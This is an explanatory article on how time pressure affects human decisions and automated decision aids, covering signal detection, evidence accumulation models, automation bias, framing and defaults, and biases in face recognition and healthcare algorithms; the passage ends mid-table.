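# How time pressure biases people, automated decision aids and the two together

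## What do bias, time pressure and automated decision aid mean?

An automated decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, label, score or alarm but leaves the final decision to them. Pilots, radiologists, missile crews and airport screeners all work with such aids, often with only minutes or seconds to accept or reject a recommendation. Psychologists have measured how people decide when time is short, and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured how people use automated advice. The two groups use many of the same terms but do not always mean the same things by them.

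An airport screener is looking at an X-ray image of a cabin bag. Software has drawn a red frame round a patch that might be explosive, and the screener has fifteen seconds to click "OK" or "NOT OK". Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, gave professional screeners this task on a simulator, and many airports apply the same time limit. The software is the decision aid, and the screener is the reviewer, the person who sees the aid's recommendation and makes the final decision. If a checkpoint sends every framed bag straight to a second search, the software has made that decision and is no longer an aid in this sense.

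Bias is error that leans in one direction across many decisions, and noise is error that scatters. A screener who consistently clears too many bags is biased (the word doesn't imply prejudice here), while one who clears a bag on Monday and stops an identical bag on Tuesday is noisy. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare bias and noise to shots at a target. A biased team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots are widely scattered. They note that an observer can see the scatter from the back of the target, without knowing where the bull's-eye is. Similarly, an experimenter can reveal noise by showing a screener the same image twice, but has to know what was in the bag to measure bias. This is why Huegli and colleagues used images of harmless bags and merged pictures of bombs, guns and knives into some of them.

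### Telling cases apart, and readiness to say yes

A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. If the bag holds a prohibited item, stopping it is a hit and clearing it is a miss. If the bag is harmless, stopping it is a false alarm and clearing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of dangerous bags that the decider stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the decider stops.

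The same terms describe the aid. In the simulator experiment, the software framed 48 of 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and put frames on 32 of the 470 images without a bomb, a false alarm rate of 7%. It was right on 91% of all images, only slightly better than the 88% that software that never raised an alarm would have achieved, because so few of the images held a bomb.

Signal detection theory, the standard account of such tasks, separates sensitivity from the criterion, which a single accuracy figure combines. Each bag gives the decider some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Dangerous bags tend to give more evidence than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the ranges, or how well the decider tells dangerous bags from harmless ones. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the decider starts to say yes. Someone who lowers the criterion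 gets more hits and more false alarms, but their sensitivity stays the same.

Two invented screeners, each with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless bags, make the difference plain.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 90 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 160 of 200 |
| Screener B | 70 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 160 of 200 |

Both are right 80% of the time. Three quarters of A's errors are false alarms, and three quarters of B's are misses. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

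d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For A the sum is 1.28 + 0.52 and for B it is 0.52 + 1.28, so both have a d′ of about 1.8. They are equally good at telling the bags apart, but A is biased toward stopping bags and B toward letting them through. Telling them to "be more careful" would be nearly useless, since A might respond by stopping even more bags.

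A and B tie in accuracy only because half the bags in the example are dangerous. Real checkpoints see very few prohibited items, and Huegli and colleagues report that airports raise the share to about 2–4% by running covert tests and projecting stored images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. With 20 dangerous bags in 1,000, A would be right on 704 bags and B on 896, but A would miss two dangerous bags and B would miss six. An airport's choice between them should depend on how much worse a miss is than a needless search. Designers of an aid face the same choice when they decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm.

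A shift in criterion can also change d′. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 professional screeners judge some bags normally and others with a greater readiness to say that a prohibited item was present. This should have moved only the criterion, but d′ fell as well. The formula for d′ assumes that evidence varies as much among dangerous bags as among harmless ones, which is probably false here because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others. A measure that allows for unequal variation, called d<sub>a</sub>, stayed level. So when researchers report that hurried people became less sensitive, based on a d′ from one hit rate and one false alarm rate, the people may only have moved their criterion.

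### Three kinds of time pressure

Time pressure means having less time than a decision-maker would take if free to choose, so a time limit does not always create it. In Huegli and colleagues' experiment, the typical correct response to a bomb took between 3.3 and 3.4 seconds of the fifteen allowed, so the limit probably rushed few of those decisions. However, screeners who are used to working fast may have responded sooner than they would have at leisure.

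"Time pressure" covers at least three situations. One is brief viewing, where the image appears for perhaps half a second and the person can then think for as long as they like. This limits what the person sees, so if their eyes never reached a knife in the image, thinking longer won't help them find it.

With a response deadline, the image stays on the screen, but the person must answer before a cut-off. They can choose where to look first, when to stop looking, and how much evidence to settle for.

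A heavy caseload limits the total time available but not the time spent on any single case. A radiologist with eighty scans to read before lunch can spend five minutes on a hard one if she only glances at the next ten. Under this kind of pressure, she has to decide which cases deserve attention, and it is tempting to base that decision on an automated aid's flags.

Results from one situation may not hold in another, because the shortage of time affects a different part of the task. Palada, Neal and colleagues (2018) provide the best direct support in *Understanding the causes of adapting, and failing to adapt, to time pressure*. They asked people to classify several items at once and fitted a mathematical model to their choices and response times. Making the items more complex changed the quality of the evidence people extracted, while changing the number of items changed how much evidence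 they required before answering. Tight deadlines made people miss some of the information, and extra effort only partly made up for it. The study's conditions do not exactly match the three situations above, since they included neither brief viewing nor an hourly quota, but the results are still good evidence against treating time pressure as a single thing that varies only in amount.

An aid widens the differences. If the image disappears after half a second while the aid's label stays on the screen, the reviewer cannot recheck the image, and following the label may be the only sensible policy. People in such an experiment could follow the aid almost every time, but that result could still be a poor guide to how the radiologist, who can reopen any scan on the list, would behave.

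### Following an aid and refusing to

Reliance is how far a reviewer's decision follows the aid, whether the aid is right or wrong. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) call reliance appropriate when people use the aid where its information is accurate and disregard it where it is not. People sometimes follow the aid when it is wrong and sometimes disregard it when it is right.

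Automation bias is following an aid instead of checking, so that the reviewer repeats the aid's errors. It leads to commission errors, in which the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a screener sends a bag to be searched because the aid drew a red frame around a block of cheese. It also leads to omission errors, in which the reviewer misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a screener clears a bag because the aid drew no frame around the bomb inside.

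The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in an experiment described in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was fallible but their instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the instruments in front of them contradicted the aid.

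Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses to the unaided group's 83.68. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other twelve. An aid can therefore improve overall performance even when it causes automation bias. Whether it is worth using depends on how often it fails and how much harm those particular failures do.

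The term "automation bias" comes from cockpit research of the 1990s. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied an engine shutdown in a simulator and warned that making checklists more automatic discourages crews from gathering information. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its faulty advice to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, applied the term to errors that people make when they treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In a later cockpit study, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions tended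 to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, which is a problem for anyone who relies on interviews.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting an aid's advice when following it would give better results. Jovchevski and colleagues describe people discounting or overriding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. The same person can have both problems. A screener who has seen too many frames around harmless objects may dismiss frames that deserve a search, and may still clear every unframed bag without looking properly.

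In some experiments, people answer before they see the aid's advice and can then change their answer. This design can detect a negative consultation, in which a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Because the first answer is recorded, there is little doubt about the advice's effect. But many real aids show their advice from the start, so a reviewer may never form an answer of their own, and this design doesn't capture that situation.

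### Why agreement does not show bias

A high agreement rate does not by itself show automation bias. Reviewers who accept 95% of an aid's recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or may have reached the same answers on their own. Suppose an aid is right on 90% of bags, a screener working without it is also right on 90%, and their errors are independent. Their answers will match on 82% of bags, both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, although neither has influenced the other. If both become more accurate, they will agree even more often.

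A moderate acceptance rate is not evidence of good judgement either. In Huegli and colleagues' experiment, 48 of the 80 alarms were correct, so a perfect reviewer would have accepted exactly those 48, or 60%. A reviewer who accepted 60% of alarms at random would have had the same rate but accepted about 19 of the 32 wrong ones. Researchers can distinguish the two only by scoring correct and incorrect alarms separately. When Huegli and colleagues did this, they found that the screeners accepted correct alarms far more often than incorrect ones.

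A person who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it, so agreement proves little without a baseline from people working unaided. Skitka's omission result is persuasive because it includes this comparison, and students without an aid hardly ever missed the events that aided students missed.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person is biased towards an aid only if evidence against its recommendation was available, and they exclude cases in which the workload was unreasonable or the person had no time to verify. On their view, a reviewer with two seconds and no means of checking is not showing automation bias, however many wrong recommendations they accept. This seems right as a rule about blame but is less useful for counting errors, because the reviewer accepts the aid's mistake either way, and because in many of the most interesting cases the reviewer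 could have checked something but not everything.

Automation bias can be weak, when people follow the aid without consulting evidence within easy reach, or strong, when they notice evidence against the aid and follow it anyway. Time pressure gives people an obvious reason to skip a check, but it is much less clear why it would make them disregard a contradiction they had already noticed. For a related reason, Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the common label "over-reliance". They argue that it can misdescribe why people with computer support make mistakes, and so encourage training or new procedures that don't address some of the causes.

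## What does a deadline do to human judgement?

People who decide faster make more errors. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and people have some control over it. If an experimenter asks for speed, they answer sooner and make more errors, and if the experimenter asks for accuracy, they slow down. But we can't tell from a higher error count whether haste makes judgement noisier or more biased. The best-developed account of the trade-off suggests that haste can do both.

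### Adding up evidence until there is enough

In an evidence accumulation model, a person adds up noisy evidence over time and decides when the total reaches a boundary. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) explains the best-known version, which covers quick choices between two answers.

As the airport screener looks at a bag, each moment gives her a small, unreliable piece of evidence that it is dangerous or harmless, and she keeps a running total. The total starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and moves towards one or the other as evidence comes in. When it reaches a boundary, she gives that answer. Seeing the image and pressing the key take extra time, typically 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, so a one-second limit may leave only half a second for the decision.

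Three quantities matter most. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the total moves toward the right answer. It is high for a clear image and low for a murky one. The distance between the two boundaries, called the boundary separation, a, sets how much evidence she wants before answering. The starting point is where the total stands before she has seen anything. If it is nearer to one boundary, she has a starting-point bias and needs less evidence for that answer than for the other.

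A person in a hurry can move the boundaries closer together. The total then reaches one of them sooner, but a run of misleading evidence is more likely to carry it to the wrong one. If the noise has a standard deviation of one unit and the total starts at a distance z from the right boundary, the chance of a wrong answer is:

P(wrong) = (e^(2vz) − 1) / (e^(2va) − 1)

This example compares a careful screener, whose boundaries are 4 units apart, with a hurried one, whose boundaries are 1 unit apart. Both have a v of 1. A neutral start is halfway between the boundaries. A biased start is 60% of the way from the right answer to the wrong one, so z is 2.4 for the careful screener and 0.6 for the hurried one.

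| | Errors from a neutral start | Errors from a biased start | Errors added by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (a = 4) | 1.8% | 4.0% | 2.2 points |
| Hurried (a = 1) | 27% | 36% | 9 points |

With no prior lean, the hurried screener decides about eight times as fast as the careful one but makes many more errors. When both have the same lean, it causes about four times as many errors in the hurried screener's decisions, though most of her extra errors are still ordinary ones. Haste therefore magnifies the effect of a lean in absolute terms. Proportionally, the effect is smaller, because the lean more than doubles the careful screener's error rate but raises the hurried one's by only about a third. A hurried person's errors are therefore not necessarily more one-sided, even though more of them are due to the lean.

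The example also assumes that the lean shrinks in step with the boundaries, which may understate the hurried screener's errors. The careful screener starts 0.4 units off centre. If a lean equals a fixed amount of evidence, the hurried screener does too, which puts her nine-tenths of the way to the wrong answer. She then gets 79% of such bags wrong.

A lean can be useful. If nearly all bags are harmless, starting closer to "harmless" saves time and is usually right. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) compares the starting point to a Bayesian prior, the probability someone assigns before seeing the evidence. An automated aid's recommendation could shift the starting point in the same way.

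Chen and Krajbich also provide some of the most direct evidence that time pressure strengthens people's existing biases. They had people choose between two ways of splitting money with another participant. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. Being made to wait had the opposite effect on both groups. So people did not all fall back on the same "intuitive" answer. No split is correct, though, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure causes more mistakes.

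Bias can also affect how people weigh evidence as it arrives. In a detection task described in *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, a model with a bias in the drift fitted people's choices better than one with only a shifted starting point. Hurry increases the effect of this kind of bias less than that of a biased start. Cutting the drift v from 1 to 0.8 gives the careful screener an error rate of 3.9%, about the same as the biased start did, but gives the hurried screener 31%, compared with 36% for the biased start. Looking for longer also does less to correct a drift bias, because people weigh the new evidence with the same bias.

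### Other ways of coping

Besides requiring less evidence, people facing a deadline may process information faster, ignore the less important cues, fall back on habit or miss the deadline, according to laboratory work reviewed in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016). Which cues they ignore depends on the task. In some experiments hurried people concentrated on the bad features of the options, and in others on the good ones. Maule and Summers think people kept the cues that mattered most to the choice.

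People under time pressure may also switch to a simpler rule for choosing. Someone with plenty of time to pick a flat can weigh rent against distance, size and noise for every flat on the list, while someone in a hurry may take the cheapest or the first that seems acceptable. The simpler rule may give better results under a deadline, because a person who tries to weigh everything may run out of time after examining only two of ten flats.

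Maule and Summers then asked 220 experienced professionals, most of them managers, how they coped with a recent rushed decision at work. The most common responses were to concentrate on the important information and to work longer, such as by skipping breaks. The least common was to challenge or ignore the deadline. Respondents who sped up more also tended to drop more information, whereas earlier laboratory work had suggested that people do one or the other. These are people's recollections of their own thinking, so they are better evidence of the range of tactics people use than of how well those tactics work.

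In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had 99 participants repeatedly choose among four options with unknown payoffs, sometimes with unlimited time and sometimes with 400 milliseconds per choice. When hurried, participants repeated their previous choice more often, tried uncertain options less and earned slightly less. Their repetition also depended less on how well the last choice had paid. In the researchers' model, participants chose faster partly because they had lower decision boundaries, meaning they needed less evidence before choosing. Lower boundaries alone would mostly have made them more erratic, but participants instead became more repetitive, which takes less thought than considering other options.

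### When a quick answer is a good one

Experts sometimes decide well in seconds. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they seldom compared options. He called their method recognition-primed decision making. A commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, and so knows what to expect, which cues to watch and the usual course of action. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action. If it seems likely to work, the crew does it, even if there might be a better option. If not, the commander adjusts it or considers the next most typical action.

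A deadline harms this process less than it harms a careful comparison, because the first option is often sound and imagining how it would play out takes little time. In the accumulation model, an expert could be thought of as someone with a higher drift rate. With v at 3 instead of 1, the hurried screener's error rate falls from 27% to under 5%, and even from the biased start it is about 9%. This is only an analogy, because recognising a type of fire is more complex than adding up evidence for one of two answers.

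Quick recognition is also only as reliable as the experience behind it. Klein and Daniel Kahneman had long disagreed about intuition, but in a joint 2009 paper they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. Fires behave fairly predictably, and commanders soon see the results of their decisions. Someone who has to recognise an event that almost never occurs doesn't get this practice and feedback, even over many years in the job.

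Klein's interviews have a weakness too, because the commanders were reconstructing their thoughts after the event. Such memories can be wrong, as they were for the pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared.

### Framing effects with one second to choose

Researchers have mainly used framing effects to test whether haste increases bias. A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same choice lead people to choose differently. People typically prefer a sure thing when the options are described as gains and a gamble when they are described as losses.

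In *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016) gave 195 students a series of hypothetical sums. With $78, for example, a student could accept a sure outcome or take a gamble with a 26% chance of keeping all of it and a 74% chance of losing it all. The sure outcome was worded as "Keep $20" half the time and "Lose $58" the other half. Both wordings leave the student with $20, which equals the average result of the gamble. Students had unlimited time to choose in some blocks and one second in others.

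Without a time limit, students gambled 40% of the time when the sure option was a gain and 59% when it was a loss, a gap of 19 percentage points. With a one-second limit, they gambled 31% and 65% of the time, and the gap grew to 34 points. The limit was severe, since students took an average of 2.1 seconds to choose without it and 0.56 seconds with it.

The hurried and unhurried blocks differed in more than time. Most students saw "Maximize your money" in the unhurried blocks and "Respond quickly" in the hurried ones, and only the unhurried blocks showed what each choice had earned. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with real payments, the same feedback throughout and closely matched instructions. It had only 13 participants, but each came for four sessions, and the gap was still larger under time pressure. A third experiment, in which 52 people had either three seconds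 or one, also found a larger gap under the shorter deadline.

In *Time to Pay Attention?*, Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021) repeated the first experiment with an eye-tracker and found a similar increase. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used much the same task with students in China and reported a far larger increase.

| Experiment | People | Time allowed | Framing gap with more time | Framing gap with less time |
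|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 1 | 195 | Unlimited or 1 s | 19 points | 34 points |
| Guo and colleagues, 2 | 13 | Unlimited or 1.25 s | 13 points | 18 points |
| Guo and colleagues, 3 | 52 | 3 s or 1 s | 4 points | 14 points |
| Roberts and colleagues | 45 | Unlimited or 1 s | 12 points | 30 points |
| Gong and colleagues, 1 | 26 | Unlimited or 1 s | 13 points | 74 points |

The last row needs caution. Gong and colleagues report that unhurried people gambled 49% of the time under the loss wording, but they also report 69% when the sure option was on the left and 57% when it was on the right. The two positions were equally common, so the overall figure should be about 63%. The looking times are also odd, because they add up to about 1.1 seconds per choice in a condition where people answered in about 0.7 seconds. In their second experiment, with 24 people, the framing gap did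 not grow reliably under time pressure (p = 0.10). The other studies are much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect in this kind of task.

### Two explanations for the same result

The best-known explanation is a dual-process theory, in which people have a fast, emotional way of responding and a slow, calculating one. Their fast response is to prefer "keep" to "lose". Given time, they work out that the two descriptions are equivalent and correct their first reaction, but a deadline cuts that correction short. Guo and colleagues see their results as support for this theory, and also cite a brain-imaging study by De Martino and colleagues. In that study, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was more active when people's choices followed the frame, and people who resisted the frame showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex.

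Roberts and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on where people look. People need time to take in information, and they can only use what they have taken in. In one second, they may get a good look at only one option, so their choice depends heavily on which one it is.

The eye-tracking data fit this well. Under time pressure, people looked at only one option before choosing on 54% of trials, compared with 12% when they had unlimited time, and when they looked at only one, they nearly always chose it. The wording affected which option they looked at first. The options were pie charts whose shading marked gains and losses, so a sure gain stood out even in peripheral vision. Under the gain wording, the deadline cut first looks at the gamble from 42% to 32% of trials, and choices of it from 52% to 34%. Under the loss wording, it had no reliable effect on either. The theory that a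 deadline simply silences the slow process doesn't by itself explain why the effect appeared only under the gain wording.

Hurried people who looked at both options tended to choose the one they saw second. Roberts and colleagues suggest that hurried people took the first option if it seemed good enough and looked at the other if it didn't. In most conditions, people were indeed less likely to look at the other option when the first was worth a lot.

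Still, this doesn't prove that looking caused the choices. Nobody assigned people to look at one option first, and someone already drawn to the sure gain may have looked at it for that reason. Roberts and colleagues had also predicted, before collecting the data, that an early look at the sure option would strengthen the framing effect in both directions. They found instead that people simply tended to choose whatever they looked at first, and they proposed that explanation afterwards.

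Gong and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to a causal test because it controlled which option people saw first, showing it half a second before the other. Under time pressure, people took the gamble 54% of the time when it appeared first and 41% when it appeared second. With unlimited time, the difference was small and went the other way. Under pressure, order had the clearest effect with the loss wording, where the figures were 71% and 53%.

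Dual-process theorists can also cite *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*. Across its three studies, people who deliberated more showed smaller framing effects, even when the two options were worth the same on average and deliberation could not reveal a better one. But people who deliberate for longer presumably also look at more of the information, so this doesn't distinguish between the theories.

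Experiments in which time pressure reduces framing effects are more informative. Svenson and Benson found in 1993 that a 40-second deadline weakened framing effects, including in a well-known written problem about a disease outbreak. Guo and colleagues suggest that people may have used different strategies with 40 seconds than they would with one. Roberts and colleagues point to the format, because time pressure has tended to increase framing effects when the options are pictures and reduce them when there is more text to read. This pattern is hard to explain if framing is an automatic reaction that more time corrects. It makes more sense if a deadline changes what people take in, since they can see the colour of a pie chart at a glance but have to read a paragraph before its wording can sway them. The attention account seems the stronger of the two, though a fast emotional reaction may help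 to direct where people look.

### Leaving the default in place

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) asked people whether they would give a ten-cent bonus to charity. Each person saw a form that started on either "donate" or "don't donate", and had either two seconds or unlimited time to decide.

Pooling their studies, which had 2,359 participants, White and colleagues estimate that making donation the default raised the share of people who donated from 33% to 78% when they had two seconds to decide, a difference of 45 percentage points. With more time, the share rose from 51% to 61%, a difference of 10 points. In the largest single experiment, with 637 people, the default made almost no difference when time was unlimited.

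Some of these people may never have made a choice, so this result may not reflect a strong lean in their judgement. The default stood if the two seconds ran out before a person switched the answer. White and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to switch in time, and in one experiment the average response in the two-second condition took 2.0 seconds, which suggests that many used the whole allowance. The default also had a larger effect on people who had no warning of the limit (65 points) than on those who did (46 points). White and colleagues think that people who knew about the limit may have been correcting for the default's influence. A simpler possibility is that people with no warning were more often still deciding when the page moved on.

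Participants did not report feeling less able to respond, which is some evidence against this reading. But designers of systems with deadlines should still distinguish between the two possibilities. A better display might help people if they are leaning toward the default, but if they are running out of time, the outcome is determined by the system's fallback action, which is whatever it does automatically when no decision arrives.

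### Biases that haste leaves alone or reduces

Time pressure does not affect risk-taking consistently. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 effects from 83 papers, with more than 65,000 participants. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the effects and reduced it in 61.5%. If it simply made people rely on a more biased part of the mind, its effects should be fairly consistent.

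Whether time pressure made people more or less cautious depended on the kind of deadline and on how they learned about the risk. It was more likely to make them cautious when they read a description of the risk than when they learned about it from experience. It was also more likely to make them cautious when the outcomes were losses, which is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. A one-second choice between pie charts is evidently a poor guide to risky decisions in general. There is no good basis for predicting whether a hurried person will be reckless or timid without knowing the details of the task.

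Some well-known biases shrink under time pressure. One is the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people choose between gambles such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, which are worth about the same on average. Adding a 78% chance of $10 makes people more likely to choose the first gamble. Nobody should want the added gamble, since the first offers more money and a better chance of getting it. Another is the compromise effect, in which an option gains support when a new alternative makes it the middle one.

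Guo and colleagues cite experiments by Pettibone and by Trueblood and colleagues in which such effects grew stronger the longer people had to deliberate. The likely reason is that the extra option can only influence people who have compared it with the others, which takes time. A deadline too short for those comparisons would therefore also prevent the bias.

A person who shows less of the attraction effect under time pressure doesn't necessarily choose better. Howes and colleagues argue that when people can only roughly estimate each option's value, it is useful to know that one option beats another in every respect. A simulated chooser that used such comparisons showed the attraction effect and also earned more than one that relied on rough estimates alone. In their model, too, the effect fades as time pressure increases, so a person can become less biased by this measure while losing information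 that would have helped.

These results suggest a rough pattern. Deadlines tend to strengthen a bias that exists before any evidence arrives, or that comes from whatever people notice first, and to weaken one that depends on comparing several things. Impatience is hard to fit into this pattern. The review *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* reports Lindner and Rose's finding that time pressure weakened people's preference for immediate rewards over larger, later ones, though one might expect hurry to strengthen it. Lindner and Rose thought this was because people paid more attention to the size of the payments and less to their timing.

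Other errors hardly change with the time allowed. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, taught people how several events caused one another and then asked for probabilities, with deadlines of 6, 9 or 20 seconds. Shorter deadlines made the answers less accurate and pushed them toward 50%, as if people were hedging. But two common reasoning mistakes stayed about the same whether people had 6 seconds or 20. In one of them, people learn of a cause that accounts for an effect but tend to lower their estimates of other possible causes too little. For example, flu becomes a less likely explanation for a friend's headache once you learn that the friend was drinking last night.

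## What errors does an automated aid make however fast it runs?

Some human reasoning mistakes are about as common with 20 seconds to think as with 6. The same is true of nearly every mistake an automated aid makes. A classifier, which is software that learns from examples how to sort cases into categories, usually answers in a fraction of a second. A rule-based aid, which applies conditions that someone wrote in advance, is just as quick. Neither has a slower, more careful way of working for a deadline to cut short. (Language models are different, since their answers can depend on how long they have to reason.)

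People match faces less accurately when they have less time. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same stranger. They were right about 60% of the time when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% when they had two seconds. Face recognition software can make the comparison in a fraction of a second, and it doesn't get worse over a long shift. A rushed officer can still cause an error by submitting a blurred photograph, but the software would make the same error with that photograph however much time was available.

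Most of an aid's biases arise during design, when developers choose the examples it learns from, what it should predict and the threshold for raising an alarm. Others appear later, when people use it on cases its developers did not prepare it for.

### Gaps in the training data

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match. Developers train it on large collections of labelled photographs, adjusting it until two pictures of one person score high and pictures of different people score low. If the collection includes few East Asian women, the software has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart, and it may give photographs of two different women from that group too high a score.

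In 2019 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested had different error rates for different demographic groups. When the software compared pairs of photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Algorithms from Asian developers had no such large gap between Asian and white faces, probably because they were trained on more Asian faces, but NIST did not examine the training data.

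Training accounts for only some of the gaps between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of the agency's later tests, links false matches to under-representation in training data and notes that they occur even with excellent photographs. It links misses mainly to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or a camera at the wrong height for someone very tall. Better cameras may therefore reduce an agency's misses without reducing its false matches.

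### Predicting the wrong thing

Developers often have to train an aid on a substitute for what they care about, because nobody has recorded the thing itself. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

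Health spending was lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The software used predicted costs to rank patients' needs, so it underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted their costs fairly accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

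The software was already good at the task its developers had set, predicting costs, so neither more data nor a better algorithm would have solved this problem. Testing its predictions against actual costs would also have missed the bias. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with the patients' illnesses.

An aid can also learn the errors people made in haste if its training labels come from their decisions. For example, a developer might train baggage software to flag the bags that screeners stopped, rather than the bags that held a threat. If those screeners were working too fast and tended to miss knives in cluttered bags, the software could learn to clear the same bags, and would keep doing so however much time anyone had.

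### Choosing the threshold

Lowering an alarm threshold, like lowering a human screener's criterion, produces more hits and more false alarms. It can also change how unequally the errors fall on different people. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec algorithm that UK police use to compare a suspect's photograph with custody photographs. It used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

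| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

How biased the algorithm looks depends on the threshold and on the measure. At a threshold of 0.80, false positives were about 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, a gap of 10 percentage points. At 0.70, they were only about five times as common, but the gap was 57 points. At 0.90, there were no false positives for anyone, but the algorithm missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 1% of the Asian men.

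A false positive harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted photograph. The two are usually from the same demographic group, so who is harmed also depends on whom the police search for. Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches when the laboratory gave each group an equal share of searches at a threshold of 0.70, but 9% when it weighted the searches to match arrest numbers.

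Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

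That fall is much larger than the laboratory's results would suggest, since even its strictest setting kept 92% of true matches. Many of the lost leads may have been false. The real database holds about 19 million images, more than 100 times as many as the test database, so far more strangers could score highly. Photographs from security cameras may also score lower than the laboratory's clear ones, in which case the higher threshold discarded many correct matches. Both probably happened, but the percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

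The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. However, the Home Office reports in its *Summary* (2025) of the test that the police setting finds over 99% of true matches. Based on the laboratory's figures, that suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm threshold that looks sensible in a test can produce almost nothing but false alarms in use. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave people a baggage aid that made one miss and eight false alarms in every 60 bags, half of which held a threat. The researchers deliberately made it prone to false alarms because designers of safety systems usually try hardest to avoid misses.

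The aid was right on 51 of the 60 bags (85%). It raised 37 alarms, of which 29 (78%) were correct. The table compares the test with an imaginary checkpoint where one bag in a thousand holds a threat and the aid has the same hit and false alarm rates.

| | Test | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
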